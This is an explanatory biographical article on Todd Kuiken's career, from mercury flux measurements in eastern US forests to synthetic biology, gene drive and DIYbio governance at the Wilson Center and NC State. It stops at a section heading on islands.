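# Todd Kuiken: from mercury research to biotechnology and AI policy

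## Who is Todd Kuiken, and how did a mercury researcher come to technology policy?

Todd Kuiken is an environmental scientist who works as a science and technology policy analyst at the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the agency that gives the US Congress nonpartisan research and analysis. He covers fusion energy and biotechnology, including the safety and security of biological research. He measured mercury before 2008, and since then he has worked mostly on how to govern new technologies, above all synthetic biology, while their risks are still uncertain.

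The dates below come from Kuiken's 2020 *Curriculum Vitae* and, for later years, from *Todd Kuiken*, a speaker biography from the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University.

| Years | Post | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | Research assistant, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Tennessee | Mercury in soil, water and air |
| 2002–2003 | Special project assistant, National Wildlife Federation, Washington | Campaign on mercury pollution |
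| 2003–2007 | Graduate research assistant, Tennessee Technological University | Mercury exchange in forests |
| 2008–2016 | Senior program associate, Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, Washington | Nanotechnology and synthetic biology |
| 2016 to about 2021 | Senior research scholar, Genetic Engineering and Society (GES) Center, North Carolina State University | Genetic technologies and their governance |
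| About 2021 to now | Analyst, Congressional Research Service | Biotechnology, biosecurity, AI in biology, fusion energy |

The Wilson Center and Genetic Engineering and Society Center biographies, both titled *Todd Kuiken*, are out of date and still list the NC State post as current. Kuiken is bylined as a CRS analyst on *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* (2023) and *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026). According to the CSPO biography, Kuiken spent five years at NC State before moving to CRS. Adding those five years to 2016 gives a CRS starting date of about 2021.

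### Five terms

Synthetic biology uses engineering principles and design tools to reprogram living cells for a chosen function, for instance to make yeast produce a drug. US policy papers often call it engineering biology, as Kuiken did in the 2023 report.

Biosafety means measures against accidental harm from biological work, such as a technician catching an infection from a culture. Biosecurity means measures against the theft, misuse or deliberate release of biological materials and knowledge, as when a technician smuggles a culture out of the building. People confuse the two terms partly because the same measure, such as a locked freezer, may help with both.

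DIYbio, or do-it-yourself biology, is biological work outside universities and companies, often in shared community laboratories.

A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring. A mouse with one copy of an ordinary gene variant passes it to about half its pups, so a variant that gives no advantage tends to stay rare. If nearly all the pups inherit a gene drive, the number of carriers can roughly double each generation while the drive is still uncommon, so a small release could, in principle, change a whole wild population.

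### Degrees and Oak Ridge

Kuiken earned a B.S. in Environmental Management and Technology from Rochester Institute of Technology in 2000, an M.A. in Environmental and Resource Policy from George Washington University in 2005, and a Ph.D. in Environmental Sciences from Tennessee Technological University in 2007. The M.A. focused on the scientific, economic and community development aspects of environmental problems, according to his Wilson Center biography. He completed it midway through his doctorate, so his policy and laboratory studies overlapped.

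Kuiken began working on mercury at Oak Ridge, a US Department of Energy laboratory, assisting senior scientists who studied its biogeochemical cycling, or how the metal moves between soil, water, air and living things and changes chemical form. Much of the job was fieldwork. Kuiken lists mercury monitoring at landfills near Orlando, flux measurements in the Florida Everglades, water measurements in Saginaw Bay in Michigan, plume measurements outside an oil refinery near Minneapolis, and air measurements inside a plant that shreds municipal waste. Kuiken coauthored two journal papers from the landfill work, both published in 2005, including one on six operating landfills in Florida.

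Kuiken's doctoral supervisor, the environmental chemist Hong Zhang, had also worked at Oak Ridge. According to Zhang's *Curriculum Vitae*, Zhang was a postdoctoral researcher there from 1998 to January 2001, moved to Tennessee Tech in August 2002, and took Kuiken on as a doctoral student in June 2003. In 2000, Zhang and the Oak Ridge scientist Steven Lindberg presented a poster on soil that released mercury in a daily rhythm even though it was kept in the dark at a constant temperature. They subtitled the poster "a mystery to be solved". Zhang, Lindberg and Kuiken published a paper on these cycles in 2008, and its title still described them as mysterious.

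### How to measure mercury leaving a forest floor

Mercury is a neurotoxin. More than 95 percent of the mercury in the atmosphere is elemental vapor, which reacts with few other substances and can travel across a hemisphere, according to *Mercury vapor air–surface exchange measured by collocated micrometeorological and enclosure methods* (Zhu, Sommar and colleagues, 2015). Land both emits this vapor and takes it up. Emissions from old mines and mineral deposits are large enough to measure fairly easily, but the exchange is harder to measure over ground with little mercury in it, which covers most of the earth's land surface. In 2009, it was still uncertain whether such ground emits more mercury than it takes up. That year Kuiken and eight others published *Application of a Rule-Based Model to Estimate Mercury Exchange* (Stamenkovic, Weisberg and colleagues, 2009), which modeled the exchange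 for deserts, grasslands and deciduous forests that together make up 45 percent of the continental United States.

The instrument for Kuiken's doctoral work was a dynamic flux chamber, in essence a box without a bottom. The researcher sets it on the ground and a pump draws air through it at a known rate. An analyzer measures the mercury in the air going in and in the air coming out. Any difference must come from the patch of ground under the box, or from the box. The flux, meaning the mass of mercury that crosses a square meter of surface in an hour, is then

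flux = air flow × (outlet concentration − inlet concentration) ÷ ground area

The quantities involved are small. One of the chambers that Zhu and colleagues used covered 0.06 square meters and passed 0.9 cubic meters of air an hour. Suppose the air enters with 1.50 nanograms of mercury per cubic meter (a nanogram is a billionth of a gram) and leaves with 1.53. Multiplying the difference of 0.03 by 0.9 and dividing by 0.06 gives a flux of 0.45 nanograms per square meter per hour. If the air leaves with 1.48 instead, the flux is −0.3, which means the ground is absorbing mercury. Scientists call this deposition. A change of two or three percent in the outlet reading determines whether the forest floor counts as a source or a sink.

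The chamber's own walls can release traces of mercury, so researchers also run it without soil under it and record a "blank". Zhu and colleagues measured blanks of 0.2 ± 0.1 nanograms per square meter per hour for the chamber in the example, close to half of the imaginary reading of 0.45. The pump speed also affects the reading. The oldest paper on Kuiken's 2020 CV, published in 2002 with Lindberg as first author, is about how the flushing flow rate affects chamber measurements.

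### What the forests gave off

For the first of Kuiken's two main doctoral studies, the team took measurements every month for eleven months of 2004 in Tennessee's Standing Stone State Forest, a deciduous forest whose leaf-covered soil holds little mercury. Kuiken, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Mercury emission from terrestrial background surfaces in the eastern USA. Part I*, reported a mean daytime flux of 0.4 ± 0.5 nanograms per square meter per hour from 301 samples. The ground emitted mercury in 81 percent of the samples and took it up in 19 percent. Emission was lower in spring and summer, under a closed canopy, than in fall and winter, when the branches were bare. On some days the flux correlated with individual environmental factors, but no such correlation held over the whole year.

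One forest might not be typical, so in 2005 the team used the same method in forests in six state parks along the eastern seaboard, in South Carolina, North Carolina, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, New York and Maine. They sampled between mid-May and early June. Kuiken, Gustin and colleagues (2008), in *Mercury emission from terrestrial background surfaces in the eastern USA. II*, found an overall daytime mean of 0.2 ± 0.9 nanograms per square meter per hour from 310 samples. Fluxes were close to zero at every site, with some periods of deposition by day and by night, and differed little between forest types. Sunlight, soil temperature, humidity and the mercury already in the air explained little of the variation on most days. Earlier work had linked these factors to emission from mercury-rich soils, but the team concluded that the link may not hold for leaf-covered ground with so little mercury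 in it.

| | Tennessee study | Eastern seaboard study |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | One state forest | Forests in six state parks, South Carolina to Maine |
| Period | Eleven months of 2004 | Mid-May to early June 2005 |
| Samples | 301 | 310 |
| Mean daytime flux (ng per m² per hour) | 0.4 ± 0.5 | 0.2 ± 0.9 |

The two means are close but not strictly comparable. The seaboard trip took place in late spring, and emissions in Tennessee were lower in spring and summer, so the season may explain part of the gap between 0.4 and 0.2. A trip of a few weeks also can't show how much mercury the northern forests emit in November.

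Kuiken and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty of measuring emissions this close to zero. The Tennessee fluxes were about as small as the chamber blanks, and the researchers called for a better method of determining and reporting emissions in such cases. Averaging three hundred samples greatly reduces random scatter, but it doesn't remove a steady bias. A chamber that adds 0.2 to every reading also adds 0.2 to the mean, however many readings there are. Chambers may also read too low. When Zhu and colleagues compared several methods on bare farmland in China, a chamber of the traditional design recorded only 42 percent of the cumulative flux measured by one tower-based method and 31 percent of that measured by another. A correction of that size would still leave the American forest floors with very low emissions, and it wouldn't establish whether they emitted or absorbed mercury on any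 given day.

Tiny fluxes matter because forests cover so much land. At 0.4 nanograms per square meter per hour, one square kilometer gives off about 1.75 grams over a year's daylight hours, and a million square kilometers would give off about 1.75 metric tons. *An update on the natural sources and sinks of atmospheric mercury* (2008) put emissions from geothermal and volcanic areas in the western United States at 1.2 to 3.0 metric tons a year, and those from mercury-bearing ground in the same region at 10 to 20. Kuiken and colleagues thought it unsafe to scale up a forest measurement this way without more research, since even an error in the second decimal place is multiplied by the same factor as the measurement. In November 2021, many years after his doctorate, Kuiken was credited with Zhang on a talk to the Tennessee Academy of Science about whether background soil is a source or a sink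 for mercury.

### Where policy came in

Kuiken began working in policy before the doctorate. In 2002 and 2003, alongside master's studies in Washington, Kuiken worked at the National Wildlife Federation, a US conservation organization, on Clean the Rain, a campaign about the dangers of mercury pollution to the environment and public health. Kuiken wrote a report on mercury deposition in the southern United States and produced a guide to mercury products, along with fact sheets and other educational material. Kuiken describes the material as serving "advocacy and public outreach campaigns", whereas the CRS post requires nonpartisanship.

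The campaign and the fieldwork both concerned the mercury budget, an account of how much mercury enters the air, from where, and how much comes back down. Governments can order power plants to cut emissions but can't order forests to, so the more mercury land releases by itself, the smaller the share of the total that controls on industry can remove. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2010 estimate, with a warning about its uncertainty, that natural emissions make up two-thirds of the mercury entering the atmosphere each year. Such estimates depend on measurements from places like Standing Stone. They are difficult to make partly because some of the mercury that "natural" soil emits today may be industrial pollution that fell on it years ago.

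Kuiken spoke publicly about this connection before finishing his degree. In March 2006 he gave a talk to the American Chemical Society on mercury emissions from low-mercury sites, their policy implications and their effect on estimates of the global mercury budget. His dissertation, completed in 2007, has "and its policy implications" in its title. In it, he combined the flux measurements with other research on mercury cycling, the threats to public health and policymakers' options to argue for better public policy on mercury, according to the Wilson Center biography.

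Kuiken took the Wilson Center post in 2008 and gradually moved from mercury to new technologies. Nine of the 28 peer-reviewed publications that Kuiken selected for the 2020 CV are about mercury, the last of them from 2009. One of Kuiken's first publications on an emerging technology still dealt with pollution. It was a review, coauthored in 2009, of the use of nanotechnology to clean up contaminated sites in place.

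## What did Kuiken do at the Wilson Center?

Kuiken worked in the Science and Technology Innovation Program at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a nonpartisan institution that Congress established in 1968 as a memorial to President Wilson. According to his Wilson Center biography, he managed the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies and was principal investigator of the Synthetic Biology Project, which the center set up in August 2008 with money from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. The program also had a citizen-science unit, the Commons Lab, but it does not appear in his biography or CV, and the center published his work on amateur biologists through the Synthetic Biology Project.

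### Nanotechnology in polluted ground and on store shelves

*Nanotechnology and in Situ Remediation* (Karn, Kuiken and Otto, 2009) reviewed the use of nanomaterials to clean up polluted groundwater without bringing it to the surface. Nanomaterials measure about 1 to 100 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) and can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. The older cleanup method, "pump and treat", extracts the water through wells, and an average system runs for about 18 years. The newer method injects iron nanoparticles, which react with chlorinated solvents and break them down. These particles have 20 to 40 square meters of surface per gram, compared with less than one for granular iron, and can be 10 to 1,000 times as reactive.

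The review covered 44 sites in seven countries. In one study, levels of the solvent trichloroethene fell by 99 percent within days. Engineers estimated that cleaning up a factory site in New Jersey would cost about $450,000 with iron nanoparticles and $4.16 million with pump and treat. Karn and colleagues estimated that using nanoparticles could save $87 billion to $98 billion nationally over 30 years. This is an upper limit because it assumes that every site with contaminated groundwater would use them, and Karn and colleagues acknowledged that some sites are unsuitable. Most of the 44 cleanups were not research projects, so the data on them were patchy.

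The risks come from the same properties as the benefits. Particles that react with a solvent may also react inside a living cell, and particles that bind pollutants may carry them elsewhere. In laboratory studies, iron oxide nanoparticles entered cells and sometimes killed them. No standard method existed for detecting manufactured nanoparticles in the environment, so nobody could say where the injected material went or in what amounts. Britain's Royal Society had recommended prohibiting free nanoparticles in cleanup until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks. The chemical company DuPont had decided not to use nanoscale iron at its own sites until someone had identified and assessed the end products.

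Karn and colleagues were more permissive. They summed up expert opinion as "caution, not precaution", and called for better detection tools and studies of whole ecosystems while the cleanups continued. They were less worried partly because the iron mostly turns to rust, which is already common in soil. But they recognized that this was little reassurance about particles with catalytic coatings. A 2020 review, *Zero-Valent Iron Nanoparticles for Soil and Groundwater Remediation*, still found an important lack of information on long-term effects.

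It was hard to know even which consumer products contained nanomaterials. The Wilson Center had kept an inventory of them since 2005, when it listed 54 products. Researchers and government agencies cited it heavily, though critics noted that it relied on manufacturers' marketing. *Nanotechnology in the real world* (Vance, Kuiken and colleagues, 2015) described how a team from the center and Virginia Tech rebuilt the inventory. The team surveyed 147 specialists and used the 68 replies to decide what to record about each product, such as the type of nanomaterial, its location in the product and how a user might be exposed to it. The inventory included a product if it was readily available to consumers, someone claimed that it contained nanomaterials, and the curators found the claim reasonable.

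In March 2015 the inventory held 1,814 products from 622 companies in 32 countries. Health and fitness products made up 42 percent. Silver, which manufacturers add to kill microbes, was the most common named material, at 24 percent of products, but about half the entries didn't name a material. The team also graded the evidence behind the claims for 1,259 products. Of these, 71 percent had too little information to support the claim, and only nine earned the top grade, which required scientific papers or patents.

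So the inventory partly reflected what companies chose to advertise. It could also undercount products. Vance and colleagues thought that it badly underrepresented electronics, because phone makers seldom advertise the nanoscale parts in their chips. They hoped that outside users would fill the gaps. People requested 557 accounts, but only about ten users from outside the team suggested any edits. Other catalogs are now larger than the inventory. *Toward Product Safety and Circularity*, a 2025 comparison of databases, lists just over 1,600 products for the inventory and more than 10,860 for the largest database.

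### Four steps to avoid a disaster

In synthetic biology, Kuiken again wanted research on risks to start before products spread. On March 1, 2012, *Nature* published "Four steps to avoid a synthetic biology disaster", which he wrote with Genya Dana and David Rejeski of the Wilson Center and the ecologist Allison Snow of Ohio State University. The center's press release, *Nature Commentary investigates synthetic-biology disaster* (2012), outlines the four steps, each of which is a line of research. Suppose a company grows an engineered alga in open ponds to make fuel.

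1. **Physiology.** How does the alga differ from natural ones? It might need different nutrients, or give off something that they don't.
2. **Escape.** What happens when a bird carries some of it to a lake? It might die, settle in quietly or crowd out the algae that the lake's animals eat.
3. **Evolution.** How will its descendants change? Making fuel uses energy, so mutants that stop making it may outgrow the rest.
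4. **Gene exchange.** Can its new genes move into other species, and what would they do there?

The answers affect one another. If the alga dies within an hour of leaving the pond, its evolution in the lake hardly matters, but its DNA may still persist after it dies.

The four authors wanted the government to spend at least $20 million to $30 million on such research over ten years. They also wanted agencies to fund basic and risk research together and to require grant recipients to work with environmental scientists from the start. Genetically modified crops had already raised similar questions, but the authors expected synthetic biologists to make deeper changes, such as removing whole metabolic pathways, and thought the results might be harder to regulate and monitor. The word "disaster" is stronger than their argument, which is based more on ignorance than on evidence of harm: "No one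 yet understands the risks that synthetic organisms pose to the environment." That is a good reason to fund research, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is.

### A research agenda for ecologists and engineers

The National Science Foundation (NSF) then funded work on a fuller list of questions. According to the grant record on Grantome, it awarded $223,916 to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with the political scientist Kenneth Oye and Kuiken as investigators. They held two workshops in January 2014, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Emeryville, California. Researchers and entrepreneurs presented projects, and ecologists, social scientists, officials and environmental groups discussed what each project might do outdoors.

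The projects ranged from crops that would make their own nitrogen fertilizer to microbes that would help extract copper from poor ore. The oddest was a glowing plant from a community laboratory. About 6,000 people had paid $40 each on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter for promised seeds. The plant's makers planned to insert the genes with a gene gun, which shoots DNA into cells, instead of the usual bacterium. US Department of Agriculture rules covered the bacterium, so they expected the gene gun to let them avoid the department's regulation, even though thousands of people would be planting the seeds.

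Drinkwater, Kuiken and colleagues (2014), in *Creating a Research Agenda for the Ecological Implications of Synthetic Biology*, set out seven priorities:

- **Comparators:** what to compare an organism with when it has no close natural relative. Risk assessors normally use the unmodified parent.
- **Traits:** which characteristics matter most to an ecosystem, whatever the source of the DNA.
- **Fitness, stability and gene transfer:** how to measure whether an organism will persist, keep its engineered genes and pass them to other species.
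- **Control:** how much containment to require before release, and which releases are irreversible.
- **Monitoring:** what to look for, where to look, and who keeps the data.
- **Modeling:** how to combine ecology and evolution. Even advanced models that included evolution struggled to predict more than ten years ahead.
- **Standards:** how to make tests and data comparable between laboratories.

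Drinkwater and colleagues wanted researchers to study fitness and genetic stability together, because an organism with a built-in containment mechanism may seem unfit for the wild, but its descendants may thrive if a mutation disables the mechanism.

The participants settled on the seven areas, but the authors warned readers not to treat the report as a consensus. They had designed the workshops to bring out as many concerns as possible. In his CV, Kuiken calls the report the first research agenda for the ecological implications of synthetic biology, which is fair if the field is defined narrowly. Snow also presented the Ecological Society of America's 2005 recommendations on genetically engineered organisms, which participants found still applied. Synthetic biology differs most clearly from the older debate over those organisms on the problem of comparators.

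In his slides *Synthetic Biology A State of Affairs*, Kuiken (2014) puts ecological issues under the heading "The Forgotten Biosecurity". This broadens the term "biosecurity", which normally refers to theft and deliberate misuse.

### Who paid for the research?

In 2015, Kuiken's project at the Wilson Center estimated how much the US government was spending on synthetic biology and how much of that went to studying risks. The report, *U.S. Trends in Synthetic Biology Research Funding*, lists no authors, but the center includes it among Kuiken's publications. Staff searched grant databases and budget documents for the phrase "synthetic biology" and asked agencies for missing figures. They arrived at a total of about $820 million for 2008 to 2014.

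| Agency | Spending on synthetic biology |
|---|---|
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | Nearly $110 million in 2014, up from none in 2010 |
| Rest of the Defense Department | About $200 million, 2008–2014 (a rough assumption) |
| National Science Foundation | About $138 million since 2008 |
| National Institutes of Health | More than $120 million since 2008 |
| Department of Energy | About $30 million a year for its main program |
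| Department of Agriculture | More than $5 million since 2008 |

The second row is a rough estimate. The Defense Department doesn't itemize these budgets, so the staff counted half of each relevant program's budget. Without that row, the total drops to $619 million. The search phrase probably caused some undercounting, since the National Institutes of Health seemed to use the term differently from other agencies.

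Research on risk received $1.8 million through four NSF projects, an average of about $260,000 a year. "Four steps" had called for $2 million to $3 million a year. The staff left out Energy Department and DARPA work on containing engineered microbes because they couldn't tell how much of each grant went to it. Even if one such grant, worth $3 million, counted entirely as risk research, risk research's share of funding would stay below 1 percent with either total, so the main finding holds despite the weak defense figures. For comparison, the federal nanotechnology program had spent around 3.5 percent on risk.

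Defense agencies provided about two-thirds of the 2014 funding. Lentzos (2015) argued in *Synthetic Biology's Defense Dollars* that this mattered, partly because of how the field would look to outsiders, even though most of the defense money paid for unclassified basic science.

### What should come before a gene drive?

Gene drives had come up at the Cambridge workshop as a hypothetical case. Researchers had concentrated on mosquitoes, but Kevin Esvelt, Andrea Smidler and George Church of Harvard thought new tools might make it possible to edit many wild species. In July 2014, they joined Oye, Kuiken and five others in publishing a policy article in *Science*. *Regulating gene drives* (Oye, Esvelt and colleagues, 2014) argued that governments must fill the gaps in regulation before anyone uses gene drives in the wild. Kuiken was the sixth of ten authors, and a note lists Oye and Esvelt as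 the principal contributors.

One reason to act early is that a drive can spread even if it makes each carrier less likely to reproduce, so natural selection can't be relied on to remove a harmful one. Oye explained elsewhere that environmental regulations did not cover gene drives consistently around the world, while animals that carry a drive may cross borders.

The article recommended ten actions to take before any release. They included research on how drives behave and their side effects, measures against the risks it identifies, and precautions in case the first assessments are wrong. In an interview with Lab Manager, the authors gave their provisional view that drives have limited potential to harm humans, and that the risks to animals and plants depend on the species and the alteration.

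Participants at the workshop had discussed a possible safeguard, a second gene drive that would overwrite the first and might restore the original DNA sequence. They wanted research on whether every use of a gene drive could include one. This safeguard would be useful, but it would require releasing another gene drive into the wild, and it couldn't bring back a population that had already collapsed. In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, also found considerable gaps in knowledge about gene drives and called for an assessment of each proposed use.

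### Are amateur biologists dangerous?

DIYbio drew much more alarming coverage. In 2012, *The New York Times* reported fears that amateurs might use published research to make a mutant flu virus, and *The Atlantic* published a scenario in which biohackers designed a virus to kill the US president. In *DIYbio*, a March 2013 article for *The Scientist*, Kuiken wrote that much of this alarm was "overblown". He thought that critics overestimated amateurs' abilities and underestimated their ethics. Jason Bobe, a founder of the network DIYbio.org, had made a very similar remark to *The New York Times* the year before.

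As evidence, Kuiken pointed out that amateurs were already policing themselves. Genspace, a community laboratory in Brooklyn, had recruited outside experts in 2011 to answer safety questions and review projects. Kuiken was involved in some of these efforts. In 2011 the Wilson Center and DIYbio.org had brought together European and American groups to draft codes of ethics, and the European draft includes the rule "Know you don't know everything." The two organizations had also launched a website where anyone could ask biosafety professionals questions.

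The center also surveyed amateur biologists online from January to March 2013, and *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013) reported the results that November. Daniel Grushkin designed the 26 questions with advice from Kuiken and Bobe. The researchers recruited respondents through the DIYbio.org message board, forums at shared laboratories and workshops, and community leaders, and offered one of them a DNA-copying machine as a prize. They received 359 replies from a community they estimated at 3,000 to 4,000 people.

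| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Where do you work? | 8 percent only at home; 92 percent at least partly in group spaces |
| Have you added a gene to bacteria in the last two years? | About 45 percent had |
| Have you synthesized a gene in the last two years? | 13 percent had |
| Have you worked with organisms that need more than the most basic precautions? | About 6 percent had (12 of 210) |
| Should there be more government oversight? | 75 percent opposed it now; 57 percent opposed it in the future |

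Grushkin and colleagues concluded that most amateurs were still learning basic techniques and were far from able to cause a deadly epidemic. They thought shared laboratories made secrecy difficult, since directors approved materials and other members would notice suspicious work. Many American laboratory directors had contacts at the FBI, and from 2015 Kuiken taught the DIYbio part of a training course for FBI agents.

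The figures undermine the picture of the typical amateur as a loner with a deadly virus in the closet. But the more serious fear is about a single skilled person with bad intentions, who needn't be typical. In 2002 Eckard Wimmer, a geneticist at Stony Brook University, recreated poliovirus using gene sequences ordered online, which showed that someone could make a dangerous virus without first obtaining a sample.

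A voluntary survey can't show whether that fear is justified. If ten people in a community of 4,000 were secretly doing dangerous work, a random sample of 359 would miss all ten about 39 percent of the time, and any it included could lie. The actual sample wasn't random, because the researchers looked for respondents on message boards and in shared laboratories, where people who work alone and in secret are least likely to be. The true share of home-only amateurs may well be higher than 8 percent. Nearly 150 of the 359 respondents are missing from the figures on riskier organisms. One of those who did answer claimed to be working on an influenza detection system, and the researchers couldn't tell what the work involved or where it took place.

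Grushkin and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They didn't offer the survey as a definitive account, and they wrote that their safeguards might not stop a determined person. Their better argument against immediate alarm, which doesn't rely on the survey, was that making a novel pathogen took the skills of a seasoned virologist and that companies selling made-to-order DNA had begun to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Both barriers could weaken as the technology improved. Grushkin and colleagues advised policymakers to look no more than five to seven years ahead, a period that ended in 2020 at the latest, and to agree with amateurs on benchmarks for when oversight should change. They thought a turning point might come when anyone could synthesize long stretches of DNA.

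Kuiken returned to the subject in March 2016 with "Governance: Learn from DIY biologists" in *Nature*, arguing that established institutions could learn from how amateurs policed themselves. This is easier to defend than a claim about what every amateur is doing, because outsiders can examine a laboratory's rules and advisory board. Genspace, for example, assessed each new member and project for safety, and a university could compare that with its own procedures. But the lesson comes from the organized part of the movement, where people had chosen to follow rules, and it offers little help with someone who stays away from shared laboratories.

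## What did Kuiken do at NC State?

Kuiken joined North Carolina State University's Genetic Engineering and Society (GES) Center as a senior research scholar in August 2016, according to *Biosafety in a world without walls*, BosLab's notice for his talk at a community laboratory near Boston. The center brings scientists together with scholars from the social sciences and humanities to study biotechnology and its effects on society. Kuiken designed and ran research projects, taught courses on natural resource policy and the ethics of biotechnology, and extended the center's work from US federal policy to international governance. He also helped create *Art's Work in the Age of Biotechnology*, a 2019 exhibition about genetics that was accompanied by a corn maze.

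He left in about 2021, though the month is uncertain. No headline in the Genetic Engineering and Society Center's newsletter archive for 2017 to 2026 mentions his departure.

### Two grants for community biology

In September 2016 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a US health charity, awarded $300,058 for work to connect "makers in biology" with regulators. The project focused on people who do medical research outside the medical system, often patients or parents facing a rare disease. They analyze genomes, raise money online for clinical trials and sometimes test treatments on themselves. Eleonore Pauwels directed the project at the Wilson Center, according to the center's *About the Citizen Health Innovators Project*, and the center credits Kuiken as co-principal investigator.

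University scientists who experiment on people normally need approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks the risks and the consent process. A parent experimenting at home usually has no such board. Participants at a project workshop discussed whether amateurs could review one another's studies, or whether one central board could serve many community laboratories. Kuiken said that experience with the website where amateurs ask biosafety professionals questions suggested that such a service needs liability insurance, which is hard to get without dedicated funding.

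The participants didn't think regulation had to block this research if patients could talk to regulators about their unusual circumstances. The project produced a tool kit for them, with some help from US regulators. It helps people who want to follow the rules, but does little to protect a child whose parent doesn't.

In May 2017, Kuiken received a larger award, shared with Daniel Grushkin, who ran Genspace, the Brooklyn community laboratory. Kuiken's CV lists the full $706,750. Open Philanthropy's *Genspace — DIYbio Labs Project* (2017) lists $454,025 for Genspace and $252,725 for NC State, over three years.

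Kuiken and Grushkin planned to visit community laboratories to learn what experiments people were doing and what precautions they took. They also planned to hire three early-career biosafety officers to spend a year in three of the laboratories, adapt standard safety procedures to them and write a manual that others could use. *Upgrading Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Mulligan, 2017) has a picture of one of Kuiken's first visits, to Counter Culture Labs in California that August. A "Biosafety Boot Camp" took place in the summer of 2019.

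Site visits could improve on the 2013 survey of amateurs in "Seven Myths", which relied on what people chose to report. Kuiken and Grushkin weren't independent, though. Grushkin ran a laboratory of the kind the project was evaluating, and both had publicly defended the movement. Open Philanthropy counted their connections in their favor, which is reasonable, since laboratories might not admit a stranger.

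Open Philanthropy, the funder, seems to have been more worried than Kuiken, who had called much of the alarm about amateurs overblown. It thought wider access to advanced tools was making misuse of biotechnology harder to prevent, and it knew of no safety guidance for these laboratories. A biosafety officer is a sensible precaution whether or not much of that alarm was overblown.

### FBI agents and homemade vaccines

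Kuiken kept teaching FBI agents about DIYbio until 2019. The course, at Fort Detrick, a US Army base in Maryland, was for agents of the bureau's Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate. The FBI's wider outreach to amateurs was partly meant to prevent false alarms. Agents learned, for example, how a community biology laboratory differs from a methamphetamine one.

Kuiken's August 2020 slides for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, *The Global “DIYbio” Community*, included two harder cases from the pandemic. Josiah Zayner, who sells genetic engineering kits, was showing a do-it-yourself COVID-19 vaccine project on YouTube. He said he wasn't trying to create a treatment, only to show what amateurs could do. Members of the group Radvac had made a nasal vaccine and taken it themselves. Alex Hoekstra of Radvac wanted "engaged consent", in which participants agree to take part and also criticize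 the work.

Both projects were open about their work, as the codes of ethics that amateurs had drafted in 2011 required. But openness doesn't make a vaccine safe, and testing it on a few volunteers without a control group can't show that it works. The codes were also written when the movement was much smaller. Kuiken noted that the drafting workshops had represented five European countries and six US laboratories. By 2018 there were nearly 100 community laboratories and similar spaces, on six continents.

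### Can a student competition show how to govern biology?

In *Biology Without Borders*, Kuiken (2020) argued for "collective governance", in which a community helps make and enforce its own safety rules. He thought it could deal with the risks of widely available biotechnology if it was properly funded. His most detailed example was the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM), in which teams, mostly of students, build living systems from standard pieces of DNA. It grew from five teams in 2004 to 340 teams from 42 countries in 2018. Kuiken was a founding member of its biosafety and biosecurity committee and co-chaired the committee on "human practices", iGEM's name for the study of how a project affects society.

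Suppose a team wants to engineer a bacterium that glows when well water contains arsenic. iGEM's safety program, as Kuiken described it, would work like this:

1. As the team moves from planning to laboratory work, it submits a form that sets out the project, its risks and the precautions. It updates the form when the plans change, and an instructor signs it off.
2. The team checks its organisms and DNA parts against a White List of those considered safe in a standard laboratory. It needs the safety committee's permission to use anything else.
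3. Biosafety and biosecurity professionals, working through an outside company, review the forms and alert the committee to problems.
4. A second company screens iGEM's registry of more than 20,000 parts. iGEM puts a "Red Flag" on parts that could be dangerous in some combinations, and a team needs special permission to use them.
5. The team tests its bacterium in the laboratory and never at a well, because iGEM bans all releases. It also bans work with organisms in the two highest risk groups.

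The committee can disqualify a team that breaks the rules and readmit it once the team has fixed the problem. iGEM also gives a prize for safety work. To earn a gold medal for its human practices, a team must show that conversations with people outside the laboratory changed its project.

In 2016 a team from Minnesota exposed a gap in iGEM's rules when it tried to build a gene drive. It got some of the components to work, but not the whole drive. The rules didn't specifically cover any of the components, because a gene drive needs no pathogen and so doesn't appear on the usual control lists. The team had built in safety precautions, and gene drive experts told reporters that the project wasn't dangerous.

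Within months, iGEM wrote what Kuiken calls the world's first policy on gene drives. Teams had to declare any plan to work on one, discuss it on a call with international experts and convince the committee that it was safe. iGEM also barred gene drives from its registry. *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* (Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues, 2020), which Kuiken wrote with 16 others, described a similar weakness in biosecurity policy generally, which still followed older models centered on pathogens and early genetic engineering.

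Kuiken concluded from these cases that the community has to accept the rules and that the rules have to change as fast as the technology. iGEM can revise its rules every year, or during the season if necessary, which few regulators can do.

The competition has advantages that would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Teams want to take part in iGEM, so the threat of disqualification matters to them. It wouldn't deter someone with no interest in competing, and even a disqualified team could continue its experiment if its university allowed it. Most teams work at universities or schools, and iGEM requires them to follow their institution's rules and their country's laws as well as its own, so its record isn't evidence of how well a community would do without ordinary regulation. The forms also depend on honesty. The Minnesota team was open about its plans, but a team that hid a gene drive would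 be much harder to catch.

Open Philanthropy recommended $940,000 over two years for iGEM's safety and security work, while community laboratories rely on donations, membership fees and paid classes.

Kuiken's other evidence was the absence of disasters. He listed alarming headlines about amateur biologists, asked whether any of them had caused a pandemic or an environmental disaster, and answered, "Of course not." That is reassuring about ordinary accidents but is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. If 40,000 students have taken part in iGEM without a disaster, the risk per student could still be as high as about 1 in 13,000, by the usual statistical rule for events that haven't happened yet. The true risk may be far lower, but this record is too short to show that.

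Kuiken conceded that copying iGEM's system elsewhere "may require new legal and societal authorities". This is a large concession, because collective governance backed by legal powers would be different from a community policing itself. It would be much like regulation with unusually close involvement of the people being regulated, which may be a good idea.

### Who may change an island?

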